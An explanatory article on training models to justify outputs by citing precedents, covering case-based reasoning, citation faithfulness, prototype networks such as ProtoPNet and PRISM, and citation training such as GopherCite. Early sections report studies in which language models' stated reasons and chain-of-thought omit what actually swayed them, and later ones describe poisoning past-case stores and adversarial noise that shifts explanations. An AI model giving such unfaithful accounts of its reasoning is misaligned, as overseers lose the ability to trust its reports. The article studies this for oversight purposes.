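# Training models to justify outputs by citing the cases they rely on

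## What it means for a model to rely on a precedent

A machine-learning model can justify an output by pointing to earlier material, such as a past decision on a similar request, a passage in a document or an example from its training data. A lender's model might recommend refusing an application and display three earlier loans that were not repaid. A search assistant might answer a medical question and attach a source to each sentence. The earlier item is the *precedent*, and the visible link to it is the *citation*. The precedent may not have helped to produce the output, although readers naturally take the citation to mean that it did. Much of the research on citing models concerns this difference between citing a precedent and relying on it.

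The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s. Its first system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes the method as a cycle of four steps. Given a loan application, for example, the system *retrieves* the most similar past application, perhaps from a company in the same kind of trouble. It *reuses* the old outcome, a refusal, as a proposal for the new application. It then *revises* the proposal by testing it against real events or a teacher's judgement and repairing it if it fails. Finally, it *retains* the new case so that later searches can find it. In the simplest systems, the reuse step just copies the class of the most similar past case as the answer.

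Whether a precedent is useful depends on what counts as similar. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks ago and reuses that patient's diagnosis. This makes sense if the physician was reminded of the earlier patient by similar symptoms, but not by similar hair colour.

### Why an overseer might want a case instead of a written reason

Language models can already explain their decisions in prose, so citing a case needs some advantage over a written rationale. One possible reason to prefer citations is that prose can leave out whatever moved the decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A guest wants a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb apartment runs out after about ten minutes of showering. As the researchers paraphrase it, the policy covers advertised amenities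 that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. The model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) received the request along with three near-copies of it whose facts called for denial, each with a recorded decision. When the recorded decisions were DENY, the model approved the refund in none of six runs. When the researchers changed them to APPROVE without changing any facts, it approved the refund in all six.

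In one of those approvals, DeepSeek cited only the policy as its reason: "The advertised hot water is a special amenity that does not function". A reader would not guess from that sentence that the recorded decisions mattered. Across 65 borderline requests, the same relabelling raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect varies by model, and the researchers detected none in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

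The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also omit what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Models usually chose that answer and argued for it. Two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the inserted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how much such results prove. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the inserted answer, and that checking for a mention can mislead because a model may also mention a cue that didn't influence it.

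Unlike an explanation written after the decision, a case is a separate object that someone can inspect, delete, relabel or swap for another before running the system again. Yao and colleagues found their effect this way. But a case does not explain *why* it is relevant. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour made them similar when the model responded to the shape.

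### Stored cases, retrieved documents and training examples

A citation can point to three quite different kinds of thing, and "the model relied on it" means something different for each.

A *stored case* is used directly in the computation. The system keeps a library of cases, measures how close the new input is to each one, and computes its output from those distances. Prototype networks work this way, comparing inputs with learned vectors tied to training examples. The corresponding counterfactual takes little compute, because it only requires removing the case from the library and computing the output again.

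A *retrieved document* reaches the model through its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to the input of the language model, which is supposed to write its answer from them. The test for reliance is to remove or alter the document and ask again. But the model may have already learned the answer in training, which complicates the test. Researchers call this parametric memory because the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

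By the time a model answers, a *training example* remains only as a small contribution to the weights, so the relevant comparison is with a model that never trained on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares a model trained on the whole dataset *D* with one trained on *D* without the source *s*. It describes two ways to score the difference. One is how much the model's loss on the output changes, that is, how much more or less probable the output becomes. The other is whether the new model's answer still implies the original one. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. On the second measure, *s* contributed to that claim if the model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would answer "3,475,000 metres", because the content is the same.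 Retraining a large model once per example takes far too much computation, so researchers often use estimates such as influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight.

The same text can play more than one of these roles. An encyclopedia article may be in the training data and also among the retrieved documents. Deleting it from the input does not remove its effect on the weights, so the answer may stay the same. Whether the model "used" the article therefore depends on whether we mean the training copy or the retrieved one.

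### A worked example with four loans

Suppose a lender's system uses three nearest neighbours, which means it finds the three past applications most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote of their outcomes. Its library holds four relevant cases, at distances 1 (grant), 2 (refuse), 3 (grant) and 4 (refuse) from the new application.

| Change to the library | Three nearest cases | Decision |
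|---|---|---|
| None | grant (1), refuse (2), grant (3) | Grant, 2 to 1 |
| Delete the case at distance 1 | refuse (2), grant (3), refuse (4) | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
| Delete the case at distance 2 | grant (1), grant (3), refuse (4) | Grant, 2 to 1 |
| Delete the case at distance 3 | grant (1), refuse (2), refuse (4) | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
| Delete the case at distance 4 | grant (1), refuse (2), grant (3) | Grant, 2 to 1 |

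If the system grants the loan and cites the nearest case as its reason, the citation passes the test, because the system would refuse the loan without that case.

If the case at distance 4 were also a grant, deleting the nearest case would bring that fourth case into the vote, and the decision would still be grant, two to one. Deletion would therefore not reveal that the nearest case had cast one of the two winning votes. Relabelling the nearest case as a refusal would reveal it, because the vote would then go two to one against the applicant. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) makes the corresponding point about language models. When several passages contain the same fact, a model can lose one and still produce the same answer from the others or from memory, so a deletion test can miss a real influence.

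In the next example, a neural network replaces the voting rule. The network takes the application and outputs "grant". A separate lookup then finds the three nearest past cases and prints them beside the decision. The screen may look the same as before, but deleting the cases from it would not change the decision, because the network made the decision before the lookup began.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call this arrangement a twin system and illustrate it with house prices. The network predicts the price, and a second module searches the same dataset for comparable houses, using feature weights extracted from the network. One early method calculated each weight by setting that feature to zero and averaging how far the network's prediction moved across the training set. Another option is to measure distance between the network's internal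 activations instead of raw features. Poché and colleagues prefer such methods because similarity in the raw input describes the data and carries little information about the model.

Using the network's weights or activations to find neighbours makes them more relevant and may help a reader spot a mistake, but the network still doesn't use those neighbours to compute its answer. Keane and Kenny therefore class twin systems as after-the-fact explanation. They also report an older distinction between *transparency*, which is how a system reached its answer, and *justification*, which is why the answer is a good one. The displayed houses offer justification. They may also have influenced the network during training, since both modules share a dataset, but showing that would require retraining the network without them or having a good estimate of what retraining would produce.

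### Correctness, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of a citation are easy to run together.

*Citation correctness* means that the cited source supports the statement. *Citation faithfulness* means that it supports the statement and also causally influenced the model's producing it. *Plausibility* is how convincing the citation looks to a person. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, spell out faithfulness for retrieved documents in three conditions. Given a statement *s* and a set *A* of documents that the system retrieved, a citation of document *a* is faithful if

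1. *a* belongs to *A*;
2. *a* supports *s*; and
3. *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" and cites a document that reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call *post-rationalization*, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The output is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization can also produce a visibly wrong citation, as when the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

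Checking whether a source supports an output cannot separate these cases. Worledge and colleagues observe that the sources that corroborate an output do not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same sentence if another model had written it. Abbas and colleagues measured the problem by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had answered from memory. Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test.

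It is less certain than the definition suggests that such tests measure faithfulness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone, so researchers have to intervene on the model's internal components. The definition gives this argument some support. Wallat and colleagues allow that a model which faithfully used a document may still give the same answer after the document is altered, by falling back on other evidence or on memory. Abbas and colleagues concede that their test would count such a model as answering from memory. Even so, a behavioural test shows an overseer whether this answer would have followed the source if the source had been different.

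A past case can also influence a decision without supporting it. Yao and colleagues showed six Claude and GPT models past cases with no recorded decision. In all six, cases whose facts called for approval *lowered* approval of the new request, by 13 to 41 points. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a past case in which a guest had no running water. Such a case has a causal effect on the refusal, even though most readers would see its facts as a reason to approve. It therefore meets condition 3, but condition 2 excludes it.

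People respond to plausibility, but it guarantees neither of the other two properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful and ask researchers to measure how faithful it is. Faithfulness is a matter of degree in the voting example too, since each of the three neighbours supplies a third of the vote.

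### Three questions, and the studies that can answer them

A system's design sometimes partly settles whether the cited case influenced the output. A nearest-neighbour vote is computed from its neighbours, so it must depend on them, and a lookup that runs after the network cannot affect the network's answer. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on the design alone, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. For language models, the evidence has to come from controlled interventions of the kind already described and variants such as the planted-passage test, which copies words from an answer into a passage the model did not cite and checks whether the citation moves there. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores such interventions separately from answer accuracy and from the match between cited and expected documents, since a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

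Faithfulness doesn't protect a system against tampering with its precedents, and can make the effects worse, because a system that follows its precedents will also follow false ones. When Yao and colleagues flipped every decision in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the false records. Clerical errors could have the same effect without an attacker. Measuring the extent of this problem requires deliberate attacks on citing systems and audits that sample what deployed products cite.

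Only experiments with people can show whether a citation helps a human overseer catch errors. These experiments have to include wrong outputs so that researchers can measure overreliance, which is when participants accept a wrong output. Good results would still not show that the citations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For case-based explanations, evidence from users was scarce for a long time. In 2019, Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found fewer than five papers in total with an adequate user test.

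## Networks that decide by comparing inputs with stored cases

A nearest-neighbour vote works poorly on raw images, because two photographs of the same bird may differ in almost every pixel. Prototype networks learn a better space for comparing cases. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its *latent representation*, and the network measures the distance from that list to each prototype. The output depends on those distances, so the prototypes influence the decision by design.

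Someone who sees a prototype's picture beside a decision may assume that the picture is a real training example, that it accounts for most of the decision, and that the network matched it for a reason a person would recognise. How far these assumptions are true depends on the network's design.

### Classifying digits by distance

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes such a network, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance from this code to each of 15 prototypes, multiplies the distances by learned weights, and converts the results into a probability for each digit. A decoder, which learns to rebuild images from their codes, can also turn a prototype into a picture.

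Training minimises a sum of four terms, *E* + λ*R* + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂, where the λs set how much each term counts:

- *E* is the classification error.
- *R* is the decoder's error in rebuilding the training images. If it is large, the pictures of the prototypes mean little.
- *R*₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example. Lowering it pulls every prototype towards something real.
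- *R*₂ is the average squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype. Lowering it spreads the prototypes out, so that every example has one nearby.

Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on images of cars seen from 11 angles. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars. Without *R*₂, some prototypes were near-duplicates and the set no longer covered the data. The extra terms reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST the network scored 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network, and on the cars it scored 93.5%, compared with 94.2%.

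Showing only the nearest prototype would leave out most of the network's calculation. For the three prototypes that resemble a 6, the weights linking their distances to the class "6" are around −11, so a large distance lowers the score for 6 much more than a small one does. The network recognizes a 6 mainly because the image is far from the prototypes of the other digits, which lowers those digits' scores. One prototype that looked like a 2 also had clearly negative weights for 7 and 8, so it served as evidence about all three digits.

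### ProtoPNet: matching parts of a photograph

According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training data are natural photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder. It takes its prototypes from patches of real training photographs and compares parts of images instead of whole ones, for example to identify a bird from among 200 species.

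1. *Encode the patches.* A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers describing one region of the image.
2. *Score the similarity.* For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell and computes log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where *d* is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small positive constant. The score is near 0 for a distant match, about 0.7 when *d*² is 1, and about 4.6 when *d*² is 0.01.
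3. *Take a linear vote.* The network multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. If both weights are 1, the two matches add 10.891 points to the species' total.

In the first of three training stages, the network learns the encoder and ten prototypes per species together. A *cluster cost* draws each training image towards a prototype of its own species, and a *separation cost* pushes it away from prototypes of other species. The voting weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the rest.

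The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the latent vector of the nearest training patch from the same species. Each prototype then encodes a patch from a real photograph, so the picture that a reader sees is the case that the network compares inputs with. The third stage adjusts the voting weights and shrinks the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on arguments of the form "it is species A because it does not look like species B".

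Projection moves the prototypes, which could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. However, the required lead is large, at more than 13.8 points with ten prototypes per class.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was less accurate than the plain version of its base network in four of six comparisons and more accurate in two. The differences ranged from 3.5 percentage points worse (78.0% against 81.5%) to 2.9 points better (78.0% against 75.1%). Adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading network with no built-in explanation. But the combined model has about 6,000 prototypes, far more than anyone would examine for one bird.

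### Why the best match may not explain the decision

In ProtoPNet, each prototype's contribution to the total is exactly its similarity score multiplied by its weight. Deleting a prototype removes that amount from the total but does not undo the effect of its training photograph on the encoder.

An interface that shows only the strongest matches creates a further problem. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with a toy network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

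| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in image A | Similarity in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image A, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin and cites the royal beak, its strongest match. Image B has the same strongest match, also with a score of 8, but its totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. Citing the strongest match therefore gives the same explanation for both images, even though the network classifies them differently.

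The citation for image A would still pass a deletion test. Without the royal beak, the royal total drops from 115 to 35, below the emperor's 47, and the decision flips. So the royal beak was necessary but not sufficient for the decision. An overseer who learned from image A that a royal beak means a royal penguin would predict the wrong answer for image B.

Soria and colleagues propose listing enough comparisons to settle the outcome, so that every image matching the list must receive the same class. Because a patch very close to one prototype can't also be close to a prototype far from the first, their method can bound the scores that the list leaves out. The list can be long, and in the worst case it has to include every comparison the network made.

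### When the network and a person see different similarities

"This looks like that" also implies that a person would see the likeness. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation makes sense only if ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a human. They tested both directions of this condition on the bird photographs.

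The first experiment looked for image patches that the network treats as similar but a person would not. The researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They then searched for a pattern of noise, too faint for people to notice, that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. In one case, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received. The species prediction stayed correct in the examples they show, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

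Hoffmann and colleagues tried the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs per network and counted it as a success if it moved any of the five strongest matches. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another.

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when images come from different sources. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice, but the network's similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers replaced a compressed test photograph with a clean version. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training set, and 45% to 50% on clean ones.

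The network had evidently learned to use compression marks as a clue to the species, but its explanations didn't show this because they still paired one part of a bird with another. I find nothing false in the arithmetic of such an explanation, since the prototype did receive that score and the score did count in the vote. But the picture is misleading because it leads readers to supply their own reason for the match.

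Even the highlighted region can be imprecise. ProtoPNet marks the area of a match by stretching its 7-by-7 grid over the full image, which ignores how the encoder used the individual pixels. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of horse photographs that carry a photographer's watermark. In one photograph, ProtoPNet's map highlighted a broad area at the bottom that contained both grass and text. A more precise method, which traces the match back through the network's layers, put much of the weight on the text. Gautam and colleagues found that most of the class's prototypes had picked up such artefacts, so deleting the affected ones would leave only a minority.

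Both problems that Hoffmann and colleagues identified have partial remedies. To counter crafted noise, they tried adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training images. The attack's success rate at moving the explanation fell from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% on the other. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell substantially, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

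The compression problem was easier to reduce. The researchers compressed a random half of the training images regardless of species, so that compression marks no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on clean photographs recovered to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable. But this remedy requires developers to know which artefact to look for.

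Later work has reduced the mismatch between the network's similarity and human similarity. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks of this kind and concluded that the problem remains unresolved. One newer design separates out the role of colour in a match but leaves shape and texture unexplained. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look more like the input than those of the best earlier method, by an average of 17.06% on five datasets. The paper used two automated measures of visual similarity instead of human judges, so the result is only indirect evidence that people would see the likeness.

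### PRISM: prototypes in a language model

Of the 53 papers in that review, 42 concern images and two concern text. Generating text is harder to fit into this scheme because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapt the scheme in a design called PRISM, which they trained at sizes of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

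In an ordinary language model, a stack of transformer layers, the *backbone*, turns the text so far into a single vector, the final hidden state *z*. The model multiplies *z* by a matrix *W* to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. PRISM keeps the backbone and adds a step before the multiplication:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between *z* and each prototype, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and sets negative values to zero.
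2. It keeps only the highest few similarities, for example 16 out of 1,024. These are the activations *a*ᵢ of the active prototypes *p*ᵢ.
3. It multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results to approximate *z*. Whatever the sum misses is the *residual*, *r*.
4. It multiplies both parts by *W*, which gives

logits = *Wr* + Σ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ

Each prototype thus has a fixed list of token scores, *Wp*ᵢ, and its activation determines how strongly that list counts at a given moment. A direct copy of ProtoPNet would instead need a separate weight for every pair of prototype and token, or more than 800 million weights for 16,384 prototypes and about 50,000 tokens. PRISM's largest set of prototypes adds only 26 million.

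The equation gives each prototype an exact share of the logits, but this is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the equation would hold even if the prototypes were random vectors. The residual *r* is whatever the prototypes miss, so the two parts always add up to *z*. The result of a deletion test also depends on whether *r* is recomputed. If someone deletes a prototype and lets the model recompute *r*, the residual replaces the prototype's contribution and the output stays the same. Ley and colleagues hold *r* fixed when they remove or boost a prototype, and the output then changes. ProtoPNet has no residual, so its vote depends only on the prototypes.

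Training therefore has to make the prototypes do most of the work and keep them close to real text. The loss has four terms, two of which closely follow the 2017 digit network:

- *Cross-entropy* penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next.
- The *reconstruction loss* is the squared length of the residual. Lowering it makes the prototypes account for more of the hidden state.
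- *R*₁ rewards each prototype for its similarity to the nearest hidden state in the current batch of training text.
- *R*₂ rewards each hidden state for its similarity to the nearest prototype.

The first two terms alone would produce useful directions with no clear link to particular passages. The last two, the clustering terms, supply that link.

### How PRISM completes a sentence

Ley and colleagues illustrate the result with a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt is about a boy called Timmy, who learns that a broken thing can be "fixed with a little ___". The model gives high probability to *help*, *bit*, *glue*, *love* and *patience*, and 16 prototypes are active. The researchers describe four of them:

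| Prototype | Pattern it represents | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | A common phrase, "a little bit" | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Less tangible ways to repair things | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The word *help* gets most of its support from P76 and P497, while *bit* depends mainly on P605. The system can also display training passages with hidden states similar to each prototype. The passages for P884 mention care and love, effort, and creativity. A reader can therefore see that the model treats the blank partly as a stock phrase and partly as a story about kindness.

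The researchers trained versions with and without the clustering terms to measure their effect. Clustering raised *prototype coverage*, a measure of how close the prototypes lie to real hidden states, from 0.179 to 0.987 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. The prototypes also became easier to interpret. In a story where the next word was *cake*, the prototype that contributed most favoured *tiger*, *gorilla* and *child* without clustering, and *cake*, *pastry* and *batter* with it.

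Removing the prototypes from the clustered model's output raised cross-entropy by about 8.08, and separately removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the residual isn't negligible. An increase of 0.64 nearly doubles perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

In the version without clustering, removing the prototypes reduced performance by 7.92, almost as much, even though they had little connection to real passages. A large drop after removing a component is therefore good evidence that the component influences the output, but it is not evidence that the passages displayed beside it describe it fairly.

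Prototypes also work less well when added after training. When the researchers attached them to a finished TinyStories model and trained only the output layers, coverage reached at most 0.473. Developers who want well-grounded prototypes would probably have to train the whole model with them from the start.

### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary, or *dense*, models that had the same backbone and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The accuracy figures are averages over seven standard tests of reading, science and common sense.

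| Training text | Parameters | Dense accuracy | PRISM accuracy | Dense perplexity | PRISM perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

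On FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, the largest PRISM model matched the dense model. Size may not be the only reason, because that model also used more prototypes and kept fewer of them active than the smaller PRISM models did. On Nemotron, a broader collection that includes code and scientific data, PRISM was 2.35 points behind. It reached 49.75% only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the dense model used. PRISM also had worse perplexity in every comparison. Training speed is less of a concern, since the largest PRISM model trained at 97.3% of the dense model's speed.

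These models are small by 2026 standards, about the size of the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The results make it plausible that built-in prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly, but they don't establish that this holds for the systems people now use.

### What a PRISM citation leaves open

PRISM treats each prototype as the centre of a cluster and has no projection step to tie it to one training passage. Ley and colleagues chose this design because a passage has only one actual next word, whereas the model has to represent many possible ones. The passages shown for a prototype are neighbours of that centre, and the model does not use them when it generates text. They may have helped to shape the prototype, but closeness alone doesn't prove it. The design also makes it about 500 times faster to estimate which training examples influenced an output, although the researchers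 leave a fuller comparison with retraining to future work.

PRISM's backbone is as opaque as any other language model's. PRISM can show that the "practical action" prototype raised the score of *help*, but not why the preceding text activated that prototype. If the backbone responded to an irrelevant feature of the prompt, as ProtoPNet did with compression marks, the prototypes could still look sensible. The prototypes' short labels are also interpretations, written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.

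Within those limits, an overseer can use the prototypes to adjust the model's outputs. In one experiment, the researchers used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, out of 16,384, and subtracted five times their contribution from the logits. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the rating for writing quality barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003. The method was imprecise, though, and 2,060 of the 17,170 outputs that originally had no sexual content received a higher sexual-content rating after the change.

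In another experiment, they trained a small controller to strengthen or weaken active prototypes on multiple-choice questions. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED that gives similar light, the model had chosen "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colour and strengthened others for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". Average accuracy on four tests rose by 2.72 points. The controller learned from questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show whether a person could have found the same correction by reading the prototypes.

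### The Prototype Transformer's different use of the word

The "prototypes" in a language model can be learned vectors rather than precedents. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a learned vector, which they call a prototype. Earlier tokens write information into the channels whose vectors they resemble, and the current token reads from the channels it resembles. Older information gradually fades.

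No part of this training ties a vector to a stored example. The researchers work out what a channel represents after training, by looking for the text that activates it most strongly. Disrupting one channel that responded to words about women lowered the probability of the word *women* by as much as 16.6% in test sentences, while disrupting an unrelated channel had a negligible effect. The channels therefore influence the output, and they operate throughout the network, whereas PRISM's prototypes appear only at the end. But the matching text only illustrates what a channel does, and the model never compared its input with that text.

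The design also loses more prediction quality than PRISM did in most of its tests, with a perplexity of 29.5 against 25.8 for a comparable standard transformer. GPT-5.1 gave the channels an average score of 6.52 out of 10 for how cleanly each one captured a single theme, while features extracted from the standard transformer scored up to 5.91. Some channels still mixed several themes, and Yordanov and colleagues advise readers to treat the labels as approximations.

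## How models are trained to cite documents

A prototype network computes its output from stored cases. Most language models that cite instead write a document's name or number as part of their text, and they learn in training when to write it. Their architecture doesn't tie that name or number to the computation that produced the sentence. What a citation can show depends on when the model received the document and what training rewarded.

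### Three routes to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the system replies "1889" with a link to an encyclopedia page. The system could have produced this answer and link in three ways.

*Answer, then search.* The model writes "1889" from memory, and a search component then finds a page that agrees. The page could not have influenced the answer, so the citation may be correct but cannot be faithful. If the system revises its answer after reading the page, though, the page can influence the revision.

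When a model searches before it answers, the retrieved page is in its input before it starts to write, so a citation of that page can be faithful. But *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) points out that retrieval does not guarantee that the model relies on what it retrieved.

A model that cites while writing produces the citation in the same pass as the sentence, usually after a search. The citation may identify a source the model relied on, but this isn't guaranteed. If the citation comes after the sentence, the model has already written the sentence when it picks a source for it.

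The faithfulness of a citation depends on when the model receives the document, which may be long before it writes the citation. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that generate an answer without citations and then trace its sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns. These late citations can still be faithful if the documents were in the input from the start.

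C2-Cite adds citations as the model writes. It starts from the premise that language models treat a bracketed number as a generic placeholder with little meaning. Yu and colleagues therefore give each document its own marker, represented by the average of the vectors for the document's words. During writing, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model compares its current hidden state with each document's average and cites the closest match. Another training term increases the attention from later words to the markers already written. The strongest version beat the best earlier method by an average of 5.8% on citation quality and 17.4% on the correctness of answers. However, the matching step looks for similar content, so a document that only repeats information the model had already learned would match just as well.

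### GopherCite: verbatim quotes and human ratings

An influential early system of the search-then-answer kind was DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*. It used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and worked roughly as follows:

1. Google Search finds pages for the question, and the model reads them.
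2. The model writes an answer together with a page title and a supporting quotation. The software restricts its choice of words in the quotation to text that occurs in the page, so the quotation is always verbatim.
3. People rate samples of these answers. They judge whether each answer is a plausible reply and whether the quotation supports it, and they choose between pairs of answers.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on well-rated answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
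5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.
6. When the best available answer scores below a threshold, the system abstains and says that it doesn't know.

Raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual search questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and 67% of a set of open-ended questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its score was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

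To achieve that improvement, the system also withholds good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, the system without abstention gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With abstention it answers 67, of which about 60 are good and 7 are bad. Abstention therefore avoids 13 bad answers but withholds 20 good ones, which may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a trivia quiz.

The verbatim rule prevents the model from inventing a quotation, but a real quotation can still mislead. Menick and colleagues stress that a claim with supporting evidence may be false. For example, a page that reports an advertising slogan can be quoted as evidence for what the slogan claims. The raters saw only the finished answer and its quotation, so their preferences could not reflect whether the model took the answer from the page or chose a quotation to fit an answer it already had.

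### Citation precision and recall

Human ratings are expensive, so later work mostly automates them. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measures with a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another.

- *Citation recall* gives a statement 1 if the passages it cites, taken together, fully support it. A statement without that support, or without any citation, gets 0.
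- *Citation precision* gives a citation 1 if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it just as well without that passage.

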